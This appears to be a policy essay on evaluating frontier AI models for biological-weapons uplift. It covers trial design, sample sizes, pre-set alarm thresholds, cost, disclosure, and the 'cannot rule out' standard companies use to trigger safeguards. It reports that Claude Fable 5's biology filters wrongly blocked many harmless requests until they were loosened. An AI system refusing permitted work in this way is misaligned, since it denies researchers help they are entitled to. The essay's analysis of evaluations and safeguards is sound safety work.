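Developers have started using harmless stand-ins in simulations. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did simulated laboratory work on three harmless organisms. OpenAI also gave models the background to 21 unpublished experiments and asked how likely each experiment was to support its hypothesis. Both tests can reveal something about a model's judgement, but neither requires a person to act on that judgement.

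The trial should include beginners, biology graduates and working biologists. Within each group, the researchers would randomly assign people to use the internet alone, the internet with the best open-weight model, or the internet with the newest closed model. The open-weight condition is important because a company deciding whether to release a new model needs to know how much it would add to what anyone can already download.

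All participants should practise using models before learning which condition they are in. A week of practice on unrelated laboratory problems would show more than the short course in Cambridge did about what models can do for people who know how to use them.

The number of people the trial needs depends on how many succeed. The table shows approximately how many people are needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting each difference at the usual 5 per cent significance cutoff.

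| Success with internet only | Success with the model | People needed in each condition |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 80 |
| 5% | 20% | 75 |
| 5% | 15% | 140 |
| 5% | 10% | 435 |
| 1% | 3% | 770 |

Detecting a tripling in the success rate from 5 to 15 per cent takes 140 people in each condition, but detecting a tripling from 1 to 3 per cent takes more than five times as many. Recording how far people get would help, because partial progress is much more common than complete success. But the Cambridge trial showed that getting further doesn't always mean finishing more often.

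### Deciding in advance what would count as alarming

Before the trial starts, the researchers and the company should agree which results would change the company's safeguards. Suppose they decide that a gain of 5 percentage points would be worrying. If the whole confidence interval lies above 5, the company tightens its safeguards. If it all lies below 5, the company may loosen them. If the interval includes 5, the trial is inconclusive and the safeguards stay as they are.

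Under this rule, the Cambridge result would not have justified loosening anything. Slightly fewer people finished with models than without them, but the interval ran from a fall of 9.9 points to a rise of 6.9, so it included a 5-point rise. The same result would have been reassuring with a threshold of 10 points, so anyone who sets the threshold after seeing the data can choose the conclusion.

Statistics alone can't determine the threshold. One option is to ask forecasters beforehand how much various results would change their estimates of the probability of a catastrophe, and set the threshold where the increase becomes unacceptable. Companies could also set a lower warning level that triggers more testing before anyone has to decide about restrictions.

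Outsiders have reason to care about this because Anthropic changed its standard for what counts as a worrying virology protocol between models. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of Anthropic's higher biology threshold, but asks what score would have crossed it. Without an answer, each model can look only slightly more worrying than the last until the total change is large. Mowshowitz also doubts the current method would catch a sudden jump in advance.

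### Cost, delay and secrecy

With three levels of training, three conditions and 140 people in each combination, the trial would need 1,260 people, about eight times as many as in Cambridge. The Cambridge trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per person, and at that rate the larger one would cost almost $16 million. This estimate is rough, because set-up costs would not grow in proportion, while working biologists would expect higher pay. By comparison, METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million. AI companies could share the cost of the trial, as METR suggests, or a government institute could run it.

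Time is a harder problem, because a trial like the one in Cambridge can't inform a release decision unless the company waits for it. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later, and submitted a final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 22 days after SecureBio got access, and a trial like the one in Cambridge takes far longer than that.

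METR mentions a continuous trial, which would keep recruiting participants and let them use new models as they come out, so researchers wouldn't have to start from nothing each time. The trial would also show whether benchmark scores predict results in the lab, which would help companies decide how much to trust the quick tests they run before a release. The results for any particular model would still arrive after its launch.

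Researchers should publish the design, success rates, intervals and threshold, because nobody can judge the conclusion without them. They should withhold the reasons a particular stand-in resembles a dangerous task, transcripts that would work as a troubleshooting manual for sensitive procedures, and any weakness in a model's safeguards that the developer hasn't fixed. SecureBio published its account of the weakness it had found in GPT-6.2 Astra only after OpenAI had fixed it.

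But if the researchers keep their reasons for choosing yoghurt secret, outsiders can't tell whether success with yoghurt is relevant to anything more dangerous. Independent specialists with access to the confidential reasoning could check the choice and publish whether they agree with it.

### How companies decide without a decisive trial

Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. These include filters that monitor conversations and block a narrow class of information related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic called the decision a precaution. It had not shown that the model could help someone with a basic scientific background develop such a weapon, but test results had improved so much that it could no longer confidently rule this out.

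OpenAI reasoned similarly. According to Fortune (2025), it said in June 2025 that it expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the "High" level of biological risk in its safety framework, and that it was worried about uplift to novices. In July, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* said the company would treat its new agent as High in biology and chemistry and turn on the matching safeguards as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI has since applied the same standard to hacking. In August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that a model had reached "Critical", its top level, in that field.

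Google's safety framework covers biological risk too. Anthropic reviewed the published frameworks of the leading AI developers in July 2025 and found that they all did. But the companies may still disagree about how much evidence should trigger a safeguard.

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can help people with basic training make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Anthropic's wording on CB-1 has become firmer. In June 2026, it said it would "treat" Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could misuse the model. By September, Anthropic was prepared to "judge" that Mythos 5.1 has these capabilities. In the system card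 for Mythos 5.2, its latest model, Anthropic concludes that the model does not reach CB-2.

OpenAI's latest position is comparable. It rated both of its November models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). High is one level below Critical, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate tests for the two levels.

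These ratings depend heavily on judgement, increasingly so at Anthropic. *Section 2*, an online summary of the tests on Claude Mythos Preview, explains that in February 2026 the company began to put less weight on whether a model crosses a fixed threshold and more on its overall assessment of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new chemical and biological weapons among the changes to the company's policy. An overall assessment can include evidence that a single cutoff would miss, but it is harder for outsiders to check. The companies also sell the models they are assessing. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gave Anthropic credit for finding and publishing its five cases, but said that such efforts are voluntary and that no US policy requires this kind of assessment.

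### Is "cannot rule out" a good enough reason?

The argument for precaution is that adding unnecessary safeguards would do much less harm than adding necessary ones too late. Unnecessary safeguards annoy some users, and the company can remove them later. If the company waits for proof and the danger is real, the proof might come from an attack.

This can justify acting on a small probability. If a catastrophe would do $1 trillion in damage and a safeguard lowers its yearly chance by 1 in 10,000, the safeguard prevents $100 million of damage a year on average. It is worth having if it costs society less than that each year, even though it will almost certainly not stop an attack in any given year.

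Critics can reply that somebody has to supply the 1 in 10,000 figure, and saying that a company "cannot rule out" a danger doesn't supply it. Hardly any danger can be ruled out completely. Taken literally, the standard is also easier to meet with poor tests, because a company that runs them can rule out less than one that runs good tests. And people may take the phrase to mean that the model does help to make weapons, when the company has said only that its tests no longer show that it doesn't.

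Restrictions also hinder science. In August 2026, two months after launching Claude Fable 5, Anthropic loosened the model's safeguards to block about 85 per cent fewer biology requests, because the filters were stopping too many harmless ones (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). It continued to block dual-use subjects such as virology and toxicology. Researchers who need help with those subjects can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. Anthropic offers this access to organisations doing beneficial biomedical research (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so it is of little use to a student or an independent scientist who doesn't belong to one.

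The loosening in August supports both sides. It shows that the original restrictions were much broader than Anthropic thought necessary, but also that a company can correct such a mistake within months. Making the restrictions too loose would have been harder to correct if somebody had already used the model's help to cause an outbreak.

On balance, a finding of "cannot rule out" is a good enough reason to turn on narrow, reversible safeguards. It is too weak to show that a model has lowered the barrier, or to justify keeping broad restrictions indefinitely. The broader the restriction, the more evidence a company should have for it, and the company should say beforehand which results would lead it to relax the restriction.

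The same phrase can also be too weak a standard, because Anthropic applies it differently to its two thresholds. It applied safeguards to Opus 4 because it could not rule out uplift to people with basic training. For the more serious CB-2 threshold, it relied in September on its judgement, held "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 falls short. Under a strict reading of the earlier standard, that uncertainty might have been a reason to declare the threshold crossed. Anthropic had already put stronger safeguards on Fable 5, covering much dual-use research, without declaring that the model had reached CB-2. This is a sensible precaution, but outsiders can no longer tell from the published threshold when the company will act.
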